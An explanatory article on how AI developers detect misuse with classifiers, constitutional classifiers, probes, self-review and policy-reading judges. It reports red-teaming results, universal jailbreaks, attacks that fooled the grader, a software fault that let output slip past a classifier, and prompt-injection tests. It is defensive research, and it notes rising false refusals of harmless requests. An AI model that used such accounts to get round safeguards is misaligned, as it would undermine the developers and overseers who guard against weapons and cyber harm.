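# Detecting misuse of AI models with classifiers and the model's own knowledge of harm

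## What is misuse detection, and why would a model's knowledge of harm help?

Misuse detection means recognising when a user is seeking an AI model's help to cause harm. The companies that run large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools, use software to flag requests, responses or longer patterns of use that look dangerous. The harms they watch for include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and harassment.

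Suppose a user pastes in the source code of a file-sharing program and asks a model to find any mistake that would let an outsider read private files. The user may maintain the program and want to fix the mistake before anybody exploits it, or may want to break into a particular company that runs the program. The request could be worded identically in both cases, and the same answer would help either user. Such a request is called dual use because it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

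A detector can tell from the text that the subject is computer security, that the user wants a flaw found, and roughly how much skill the job takes, but not who the user works for, whether the program's owner has agreed to the search, or what will happen to the answer. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups for the detectors on its model Claude Fable 5, and the file-sharing request could fall into two of them. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use. Finding flaws that other widely available models would miss is high-risk dual use, and so is writing code to exploit them. The other two groups are prohibited use, which includes ransomware, and benign use, which includes repairing a known flaw. According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and on whose authority.

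A request seldom proves either of those things, so the company also collects this information in another way. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a programme in which security professionals apply for verification. Approval lifts the blocks on dual-use work, but ransomware and mass data theft stay blocked for everyone.

The line between low and high risk depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond what other available tools provide. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw for an attacker in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have provided a lot of uplift, but finding it today provides none because every scanner already detects it. The right decision about the same request can therefore change over the years.

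Most detectors are classifiers, models that score how likely a text or conversation is to belong to a harmful category. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any score above it. In the file-sharing example, blocking the program maintainer's harmless request is a false positive, and letting the attacker's request through is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. No threshold can classify both requests correctly, because they are worded identically and so receive the same score.

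Some false negatives are accidental, but a determined user can also cause them deliberately. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a class of harmful behaviour and are far more concerning.

### Topic, harmfulness and intent

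To identify "harmful requests", a detector may have to judge the topic of a conversation, the harm an answer would do, or the intent of the person asking. People often treat these as one judgement, but they can differ for the same request.

A request's topic is the easiest signal to read and the least informative. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made up of 115 sets of requests. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same underlying task, with the subject, the kind of help and the level of detail kept as constant as possible. A detector that responded only to topic would score all three versions alike. It would also block a lot of ordinary work, such as taking malware apart to study it and teaching people about attacks, both of which Anthropic includes in its benign group.

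Judging how harmful an answer would be avoids some guesswork about the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's own models. Two prompts asked for the same technical information about igniting a material used in fireworks, one in the neutral tone of an engineering exercise and the other more bluntly. The model o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the blunt one, although the potential harm of the information was the same. Under OpenAI's later policy, the model therefore considers whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Stated intent still counts, so a user who announces a plan to blow up a building should be refused even general information.

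Vague answers can be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the replies of 20 models to dual-use prompts and rated 58% of the high-level answers that stayed on the risky topic as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The figure was 19% when the model recast the request as a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Models may well give vaguer answers to the riskier prompts, which would explain part of the pattern. But a general explanation can still reveal a weak spot, and a detector that looks only for step-by-step instructions will miss such an explanation.

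Intent is the hardest of the three to judge, and people struggle with it too. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators to read difficult prompts, write down what the user was trying to achieve, and then label each prompt safe or harmful. On prompts that more than one person labelled, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The new labels matched those in the source dataset for only 72% of prompts. The study chose prompts on which existing classifiers were unsure, so everyday traffic should be easier, but on cases like these a detector has no settled answer to learn from. Classifiers still did better when they learned to write out the user's goal before giving a label than when they learned to give the label alone.

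### Using what the model knows

Many current detectors are built on the idea that the knowledge that lets a model help with harm also lets it recognise harm. A model that can find an exploitable flaw has information about what such flaws look like, what attackers do with them and which steps come next. The model can use that information to link a question to an attack even when the question contains no alarming words. "Knowledge" here means only information that is stored in the model and affects its output.

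There is decent evidence that models have such knowledge and often fail to act on it. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely, showed the model each prompt again without its answer, and asked whether the right response was full help, limited help or refusal. In many cases the model now chose limited help or refusal. In many others it still chose full help, so it had also failed to recognize the problem. The proportions varied a lot between models. Because the test covered only prompts with unsafe answers, it doesn't show how often the same models would call for restraint on harmless requests, which matters a great deal for a detector.

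*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in assistants that take in video and speech from a wearer's point of view, such as those in smart glasses. It tested 10 models on 2,902 harmful queries and scored separately whether a model refused and whether it could identify the user's aim, the person at risk and the likely consequence. Models often identified the harm and helped anyway.

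In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model's ability to recognize harm is tied to its ability to produce it. They located the parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) that contributed most to harmful answers and least to ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Removing between five and ten parameters in every million sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. The damaged models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the danger. They also refused more readily, and the researchers had to get past those refusals to measure this understanding. Further training on harmful examples brought back most of the harmful output, so the underlying knowledge had largely survived.

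This complicates the central idea, because producing harm and recognising it seem to rely on largely separate parameters. A model might still recognise harm after losing much of its ability to produce it. The main experiments used open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues present the work as insight into how models are organised, not as a defence ready for use.

Developers put a model's knowledge to work in three ways:

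- A model can write training examples for a classifier. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, learn from examples that a model generates from written rules.
- A model can judge a request or response directly, when a developer gives it the text and asks whether it breaks a policy.
- A developer can read the knowledge out of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A very small classifier trained on these numbers, called a probe, does the reading, and nobody has to ask the model anything.

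All of these leave the dangerous knowledge in place and add a check on its use. Refusal training also leaves it in place, but it changes how the model itself replies, so the same model both answers the user and guards against misuse. Capability removal tries to make the model unable to do the dangerous task at all, by filtering its training data or changing its parameters. In the file-sharing example, that would stop the attacker but also leave the maintainer without help.

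### From word lists to Llama Guard

The oldest automatic filters match text against a list of forbidden words. They take little compute, but they can flag a news report that contains a listed word and miss a threat that doesn't. Trained classifiers for online comments improved on these filters. One of these, Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, scores comments for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat.

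OpenAI brought the approach to language models. Its *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) announced a free service for software developers, built on the company's GPT models, that checked text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for content promoting self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built it. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so random sampling found almost no examples to train on. The team instead used the current version of the classifier to pick out likely or uncertain cases for people to label, which found up to 22 times as many examples of undesired content. For categories with almost no data, the team had the language model GPT-3 write examples, an early use of a model's knowledge of harmful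 text to build a detector.

The classifier also learned shortcuts. It could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. A larger limitation for misuse detection was that a polite request for help breaking into a computer fit none of the classifier's categories, which were sex, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

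Another line of work had models check their own answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a model criticised and revised its answers against written principles, and the revised answers became training data. The purpose was to make the model better behaved, but the method depended on the model's ability to recognise harmful answers.

A year later Meta released a detector that was itself a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation tools suited chat assistants poorly because they enforced one fixed policy, ran on small models, and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an assistant supplying it. The team started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, trained the model further on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. The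 model takes the conversation, a written list of categories, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. Its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word serves as the score. An operator can change the policy by editing the list. The categories had also changed, and several now covered text that could help someone plan a crime or obtain a weapon, which is much closer to misuse than offensive language is.

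### Why models that refuse still get separate detectors

Most commercial assistants had refusal training by then. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says Google DeepMind added monitoring because current training methods do not make refusal robust enough against people who set out to defeat it. Experiments by Orgad and colleagues suggest why. Refusal blocked access to abilities that the model still had, so a jailbreak that got past refusal made all of them available.

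A separate detector gives an attacker a second obstacle, which developers can change without changing the model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

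Detectors also give developers more ways to respond to misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are prompted or specially trained Claude models. When a classifier raises an alert, Anthropic can add cautionary instructions to the conversation, stop the reply or investigate the account. On Fable 5, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback.

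Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service. A probe costs far less because it uses activations the model has already computed while answering.

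## How is a classifier trained from written rules about harm?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but real requests for help with a chemical weapon are rare. Markov's team at OpenAI used GPT-3 to write some of the missing examples, and Anthropic built a whole method on this idea. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people write the rules and a language model uses them to generate harmful and harmless training examples.

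The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that would help non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Building such a weapon takes many steps, and non-experts can't check the model's answers, so they need detailed, reliable help with nearly every question. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to them. The safeguard also had to be affordable, avoid disrupting ordinary users and adapt quickly to new threats. The resulting system has an input classifier, which checks requests, and an output classifier, which checks responses as the model generates them.

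### Writing the constitution

A classifier's constitution is the set of written rules for what it should flag and what it should allow. The one that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons. Its short list of harmful content includes acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents. It also includes ways of getting around export controls and suppliers' checks.

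The harmless side is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, cleaning products, batteries and school laboratory work. It also includes phishing, ransomware and counterfeit money, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons. Other safeguards have to catch those, because this classifier is only meant to detect chemical weapons content. The rest is everyday help, such as workout plans and essays, and some entries that share words with the harmful side, such as purifying natural gas or getting into a college laboratory. The entries with shared words presumably keep the classifier from treating "purification" or "laboratory" as a sign of danger.

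Rules that describe harmless content also help a classifier catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples generated from these rules, and including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Both versions also trained on a fixed pool of harmless text, so the improvement came from the examples based on the rules. These examples probably help by allowing a lower threshold for blocking. A developer sets the threshold so that the system blocks only a small share of harmless requests. If the classifier gives high scores to some harmless chemistry requests, the developer has to raise the threshold, and more harmful requests then fall below it.

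### Generating the examples

A "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, writes requests across all the categories in the constitution. It then writes harmful and harmless responses to them, and another model removes any refusals. The team found this filtering crucial. A refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the output classifier to flag refusals.

The team then varied the examples without changing their meaning or labels. It translated them, paraphrased them, changed the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also combined these changes. Classifiers improved with more kinds of variation, more training data and larger underlying models.

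A language model can also invent attacks. For the prototype, the team gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write long conversations using new techniques. Many of these attacks got a response that didn't answer the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose responses overlapped enough with an unrestricted model's answer, and balanced them with a similar number of innocent questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and innocent questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples. The later chemical-weapons classifiers were trained without this material, because the supposedly innocent questions were too close to the harmful categories and made the training signal less clear.

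Last, the team added a pool of harmless requests and responses, which it collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations. Synthetic examples cover what the rule writers thought of, and a broad pool of ordinary text gives the classifier some practice with everything else.

### Training the input classifier

The input classifier is a language model with further training. It receives the request inside a template that describes the task and ends with an unfinished verdict on whether the conversation was harmful. The model completes the verdict by predicting what comes next. Llama Guard used much the same approach.

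The input classifier also learns to flag attempts to set up a private code with the model. The output classifier receives only the response, so it could miss harmful content written in that code.

Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: one with only its initial training on text, one that had also learned to be helpful and harmless, and one with additional helpful-only training. The first made the best classifier. They suggest that the later training leaves a model with its own idea of harm, which then interferes with the written rules. For instance, a model might have learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the written rules cover only chemical weapons. The method therefore uses the model's knowledge of chemistry but relies on the written rules, rather than the model's own judgement, to decide what to block.

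### Scoring a response while the model writes it

Chat assistants show their responses as they write them. If a classifier waited for the full response, the user would either have to wait too or see harmful text before the classifier could act. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. As soon as a score passes the threshold, the system stops the response.

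Each score is a prediction of whether the whole response will turn out to be harmful, based only on the part written so far. The training examples have one label for the entire response, *y*, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For a response of *T* tokens, training minimises

loss = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(*y*, *p_t*), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*

Here *p_t* is the classifier's score after *t* tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log *p_t* for a harmful response and −log(1 − *p_t*) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling, and λ sets its weight.

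The loss labels even the first few words of a harmful response "harmful", although an opening such as "To begin, you will need" also appears in harmless responses, such as cake recipes. If one in five training responses with that opening is harmful, the score that minimises the second part of the loss at that point is 0.2 rather than 1. The score should then rise or fall as the text becomes more specific.

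There is a further complication, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and three successive scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The response ends at the second token, and the classifier's change of mind at the third does the user no good. Training on the separate scores would still reward that change of mind. The team therefore wanted to train on the highest score so far, which makes a false alarm count against the classifier at every later token too. Unfortunately, only the highest-scoring token then receives a correction, and this can make training unstable. The solution was to move gradually from one to the other:

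*p_t* = (1 − ω) · *s_t* + ω · max(*s_1*, …, *s_t*)

The classifier's raw score at each token is *s_t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The team scored outputs token by token because this was simpler to run on a live response, although the input classifier's sentence-completion format was somewhat more accurate for outputs too. Stopping a response partway leaves the earlier text on the user's screen. When the team cut off responses to jailbreak prompts at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them, the visible part was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

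Other groups have tried different ways of deciding when to stop a response. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) argues that detectors built for complete responses tend to act late on partial ones, and trains a monitor on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels for individual tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a detector that estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial response would be, so it can step in before the harmful part appears. According to *SentGuard* (2026), single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, so its detector checks whole sentences and holds each one back until it passes. Anthropic hasn't released its classifiers, so outsiders can't easily test these designs against them.

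### What the 2025 tests found

The first version Anthropic tested was a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard that same model. The company invited 405 people to attack it over two months, and 183 actively took part. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Each had a list of ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. A language model checked each answer for the key details that an unrestricted model tended to give, and the answer passed if it contained at least half as many.

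None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under the stricter standard of matching an unrestricted model's level of detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across several reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Some of the best attacks also succeeded more by fooling the grader than by getting past the classifiers, for example by producing very long answers that scored points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a fault in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

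The team then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see what each layer contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

For the second version, the team built its classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the harmless rules and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, reports a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation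 needed by 23.7%. This version is much more practical than the prototype, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would stop a person who studies the system and adjusts.

In a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Four participants passed all eight levels, all of them after the first five days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. The other two got answers to every question but had no single method that met Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak.

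The demonstration showed that a universal jailbreak was possible but took a lot of work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The answers they obtained usually contained less detail than an unrestricted model's, although this may be largely because they moved on as soon as an answer passed. Participants also had an easier task than real attackers would, because they could see from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

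All these results date from early 2025 and concern models that Anthropic has since replaced. They don't carry over directly even to the classifiers it deployed that May, which were smaller and had a stricter limit on false positives.

### Changing the policy by retraining

The main advantage of written rules is that a developer can change the policy without collecting new real conversations. The developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such update, which rewrote the company's biology rules to allow more harmless requests. Written rules also make the intended policy easy to inspect and debate. The same labelled examples can train other detectors, including probes.

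The same process can be used to update a classifier against new attacks. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's red-teaming and split them by date. A language model wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and the team added these variations to the training data. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The later attacks came from the same red-teaming programme as the earlier ones, so an unfamiliar kind of attack would probably be harder to stop.

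### Gaps in the rules

A classifier checks a request using only what it learned from its training examples, not the full constitution. It may therefore never have learned about a danger that the rule writers left out.

Sometimes an AI company's staff can't know what to include in the rules, because much of what would reveal a nuclear weapons project is secret. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year testing models and drew up a list of warning signs. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency prepared the list at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share the contents. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran hundreds of synthetic prompts through it and had the agency check the results. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private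 partnership* reports that the classifier distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing.

Rules can also be too broad. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input classifier from Astroware AI that follows Anthropic's general method but is free to download. Its constitution divides 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories because a model asked for examples of a broad category tends to produce the same few obvious cases. The coverage of the training data therefore depends on how finely the rules divide the subject. Narrow categories also make it possible to name the innocent requests that look most like harmful ones, such as questions about fire investigation in the case of arson. The generating model then writes pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

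More detailed rules can also help people and models agree on labels. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses long definitions of each category and treats the resulting labels as a reference for training and testing other detectors.

### Gaps in the generated examples

Even good rules can produce misleading training examples. Synthetic requests tend to be grammatical, explicit and similar to one another, whereas real users write fragments and make typing errors. A classifier trained on synthetic requests may learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote them instead of the harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* tries to avoid this by basing each synthetic request on the length, tone and wording of a real one.

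*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports a clear case of a classifier learning the wrong thing. The classifier reads the user's request and scores the response token by token. In its first training set, about 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well by judging the request and largely ignoring the response.

To check whether the classifier was basing its decision on the request, the team built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The classifier flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. These results are what we would expect if the classifier was relying on the request.

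To fix this, Lenin and colleagues added 106,043 training responses, about half safe and half harmful, written in pairs to isolate the difference. In an early attempt, different models wrote the two halves of each pair. Accuracy on the test pairs rose to 88%, but results on six public benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers think the classifier had partly learned to tell the two writers apart, so they had the same model write both halves. The final version averages the original classifier's parameters with those of the retrained one. On the benchmarks, its false positive rate was 14.3%, down from 23.0%, and it missed 19.5% of harmful responses, down from 30.2%.

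Anthropic's 2025 output classifier couldn't take this shortcut because it wasn't given the request. But that meant it could misjudge responses that make sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that takes both the request and the response as input.

The generating model's knowledge also limits the classifier. If the generating model hasn't learned that a material or method is dangerous, it won't write an example about it unless the rules list it as dangerous. If it gets the chemistry wrong, the classifier may learn the wrong warning signs. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, but it should matter most when the guarded model has more knowledge than the generating model.

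The classifier also needs knowledge of the subject. The Haiku-based system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives.

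## Can a model judge harmful requests itself?

Anthropic's classifiers learned their rules from a large set of generated examples. A developer can skip that training and give a general model the policy and a conversation to judge. The developer then only has to edit the text to change the policy.

The judge can be a second model or the same model that answered the user, reviewing its own answer in a new context without the user's messages. Some developers use a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its verdict, and train it to apply whatever policy it is given.

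All of these arrangements depend on a model's ability to recognize harmful content. Self-review tests this ability most directly, because the same model writes the harmful text and then judges it.

### Self-review

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji tested self-review on two small models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). They used 300 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A separate classifier counted an attack as successful if the answer carried out the harmful task.

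The team's first design put an input classifier in front of the model and, to spare ordinary users, added protection only to requests that the classifier flagged. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, so they reached the model without protection. Those 116 requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on this design, and the team dropped the classifier.

The final design treats every request the same way. It marks the user's message as data rather than instructions and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. After the model writes its answer, the design has the same model check that answer for harm in a new context. The model gives a one-word verdict, and if it is "harmful", the user sees a refusal instead of the answer.

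The table shows the share of behaviours on which attacks succeeded. In the "one attempt" columns, each behaviour had a single fixed prompt from the benchmark. In the "ten attempts" columns, another language model wrote the attack prompts and could revise them after each failure.

| Protection | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, one attempt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
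| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus self-review | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The full design did best in every column, but a persistent attacker still succeeded on nearly half of the behaviours with Qwen. Persistence seems to have mattered more than feedback from Qwen's answers. On a sample of 100 behaviours, an attacker that never saw the answers beat the full design on 41 and one that did see them beat it on 48, but the difference was not significant.

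Bayoumi and colleagues also kept every answer that the review suppressed, so the review's effect can be measured. With one attempt per behaviour, the input protections alone would have let through harmful answers on 18.3% of behaviours for Qwen and 6.0% for Llama. The review cut these figures to 9.7% and 4.0%, which means Qwen caught about 26 of its own 55 harmful answers and Llama caught about 6 of its 18.

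Both models therefore missed more than half of the harmful text they reviewed, which is far from reliable detection. These answers had already got past the model's refusal training and the input protections, so they were probably harder to recognise than most.

The two models differed much more under repeated attack. The full design's failure rate rose by 35.3 percentage points on Qwen but only 7.7 on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues connect this to the design's dependence on each model's own judgement. But much of Llama's advantage may come from how it answers requests rather than how it reviews answers. The safety reminder alone had already held the success rate of attacks on Llama to 16.3%, and the full design's further 4.7-point improvement was not statistically significant.

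The protections also blocked harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, wrongful refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. Self-review caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 wrongful refusals and 4 of Llama's 64. Using self-review without the input protections might therefore lead to far fewer wrongful refusals, but the study did not test it.

### Why a model can help in one context and object in another

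A model can write something harmful and then label it harmful a moment later because its inputs are different each time. When it answers a user, it receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any attached documents as one sequence of text. It has no reliable way to treat part of that sequence as data rather than instructions, so a cleverly worded message can override what the developer wrote. When the model reviews the answer, it receives only the answer and an instruction to check it, so the user's wording can no longer influence the result directly.

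An answer can also make explicit what the request left vague. A request to find "any mistake" in a file-sharing program has many possible answers, most of them useful to the program's maintainer. If the answer is a finished tool for breaking into other people's copies of the program, it is much easier to classify than the request.

Orgad and colleagues found that models have separate parameters for producing harm and recognising it. A prompt that gets a model to produce harm may therefore leave its ability to recognise harm intact.

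A fresh context also removes useful information. For example, a user's stated plan to attack a particular company may appear only in the request. A judge that reads the whole exchange can consider the plan, but it also reads whatever the attacker wrote to influence the first model.

### Shared blind spots

A fresh context doesn't give a model new knowledge, so a model that never learned that a material is dangerous will probably miss the danger both when it answers and when it reviews. In the test by Uppaal and colleagues, for example, models often still recommended full help when they looked again.

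How much a reviewer helps depends on how far its mistakes overlap with the model's. Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests, and a reviewer misses 10% of harmful answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful requests lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user. If the reviewer misses exactly the answers that the model wrongly gives, the figure is 10%, the same as with no reviewer.

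Bayoumi and colleagues measured how often their two input protections, data marking and a safety reminder, failed on the same behaviours. Both depend on Qwen following an added instruction. The reminder failed on 73% of the behaviours where repeated attacks beat the data marking, compared with 60.3% of all behaviours, so the overlap was only moderately greater than chance.

Using a different model as the judge should reduce the overlap, and so should training the judge separately from the model it checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the safeguards are less likely to fail together. But two models can share blind spots even if different companies built them, because they may have learned from much of the same text. Developers also use one model's labels to train another, which can pass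 on the first model's mistakes.

### Reading a policy at run time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a detector that receives the policy together with the text it has to judge, whereas a conventional classifier is never given the policy it enforces. The developer can write any policy, so a video-game forum could use one that covers posts about cheating.

OpenAI first built this kind of detector for internal use, as a tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave a model policies and texts to label, and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. This taught the model to apply policies in general, so it needs no further training when given a new one. OpenAI says updating a policy this way is faster than retraining a classifier. The company often launches new models with a strict policy, then adjusts it as it learns more about the risks.

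The public version, gpt-oss-safeguard, comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *CourtGuard* (2026), a project on adapting safety judgements to new policies, shows how a developer might run the smaller one. In its setup, a system message sets the amount of reasoning, a developer message contains the detailed policy, and a user message contains the suspicious prompt and the response to it. The model returns its reasoning and final verdict separately.

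OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies to each text at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from, 43.2% for the much more capable GPT-5-thinking, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

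These scores understate how accurately the models judge each policy. If there were ten policies, a model that judged each one correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right only about 46% of the time. The comparison between models is more informative, and it suggests that practice in applying policies can make up for a smaller model's weaker general ability.

The differences were smaller on two public tests. These used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the detector flags. On the moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 82.9% and GPT-5-thinking scored 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, GPT-5-thinking scored 81.0% and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 79.3%.

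OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The company recommends the policy-reading approach for new or changing harms, subtle subjects, and cases where a developer has too few examples to train a classifier.

A judge that reads untrusted text may also follow instructions hidden in it. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick its models into writing a phrase that the developer's message had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 78.9% of cases, compared with 90.9% for the general model it came from, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why it did worse. The models were acting as chat assistants, so the test doesn't show how often such a trick would change a judge's verdict. But a judge set up as in *CourtGuard* also gets its rules in the developer's message and the suspicious text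 in the user's, so it is worth testing for the same weakness.

### What reasoning adds and what it costs

Ferrao and colleagues found that their classifiers performed better when they wrote out the user's goal first, which suggests that reasoning helps. The improvement from 32.5% to 46.3% doesn't show this, because both of those models reason before they answer.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves overall accuracy in safety detection but can reduce recall, the share of harmful cases caught, at critical operating points. An operating point is the balance between false positives and false negatives produced by a particular threshold.

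A likely explanation is that reasoning makes a model's scores more extreme. A model that answers without reasoning first might assign a probability of 0.6 to "unsafe" for one request and 0.8 for another, and an operator can set a threshold between them. If the model first writes a paragraph concluding that each request is unsafe, it will probably assign both a probability close to 1, which leaves the operator much less room to adjust the detector.

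Reading a model's written reasoning helps people find unclear wording in a policy. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the policy correctly.

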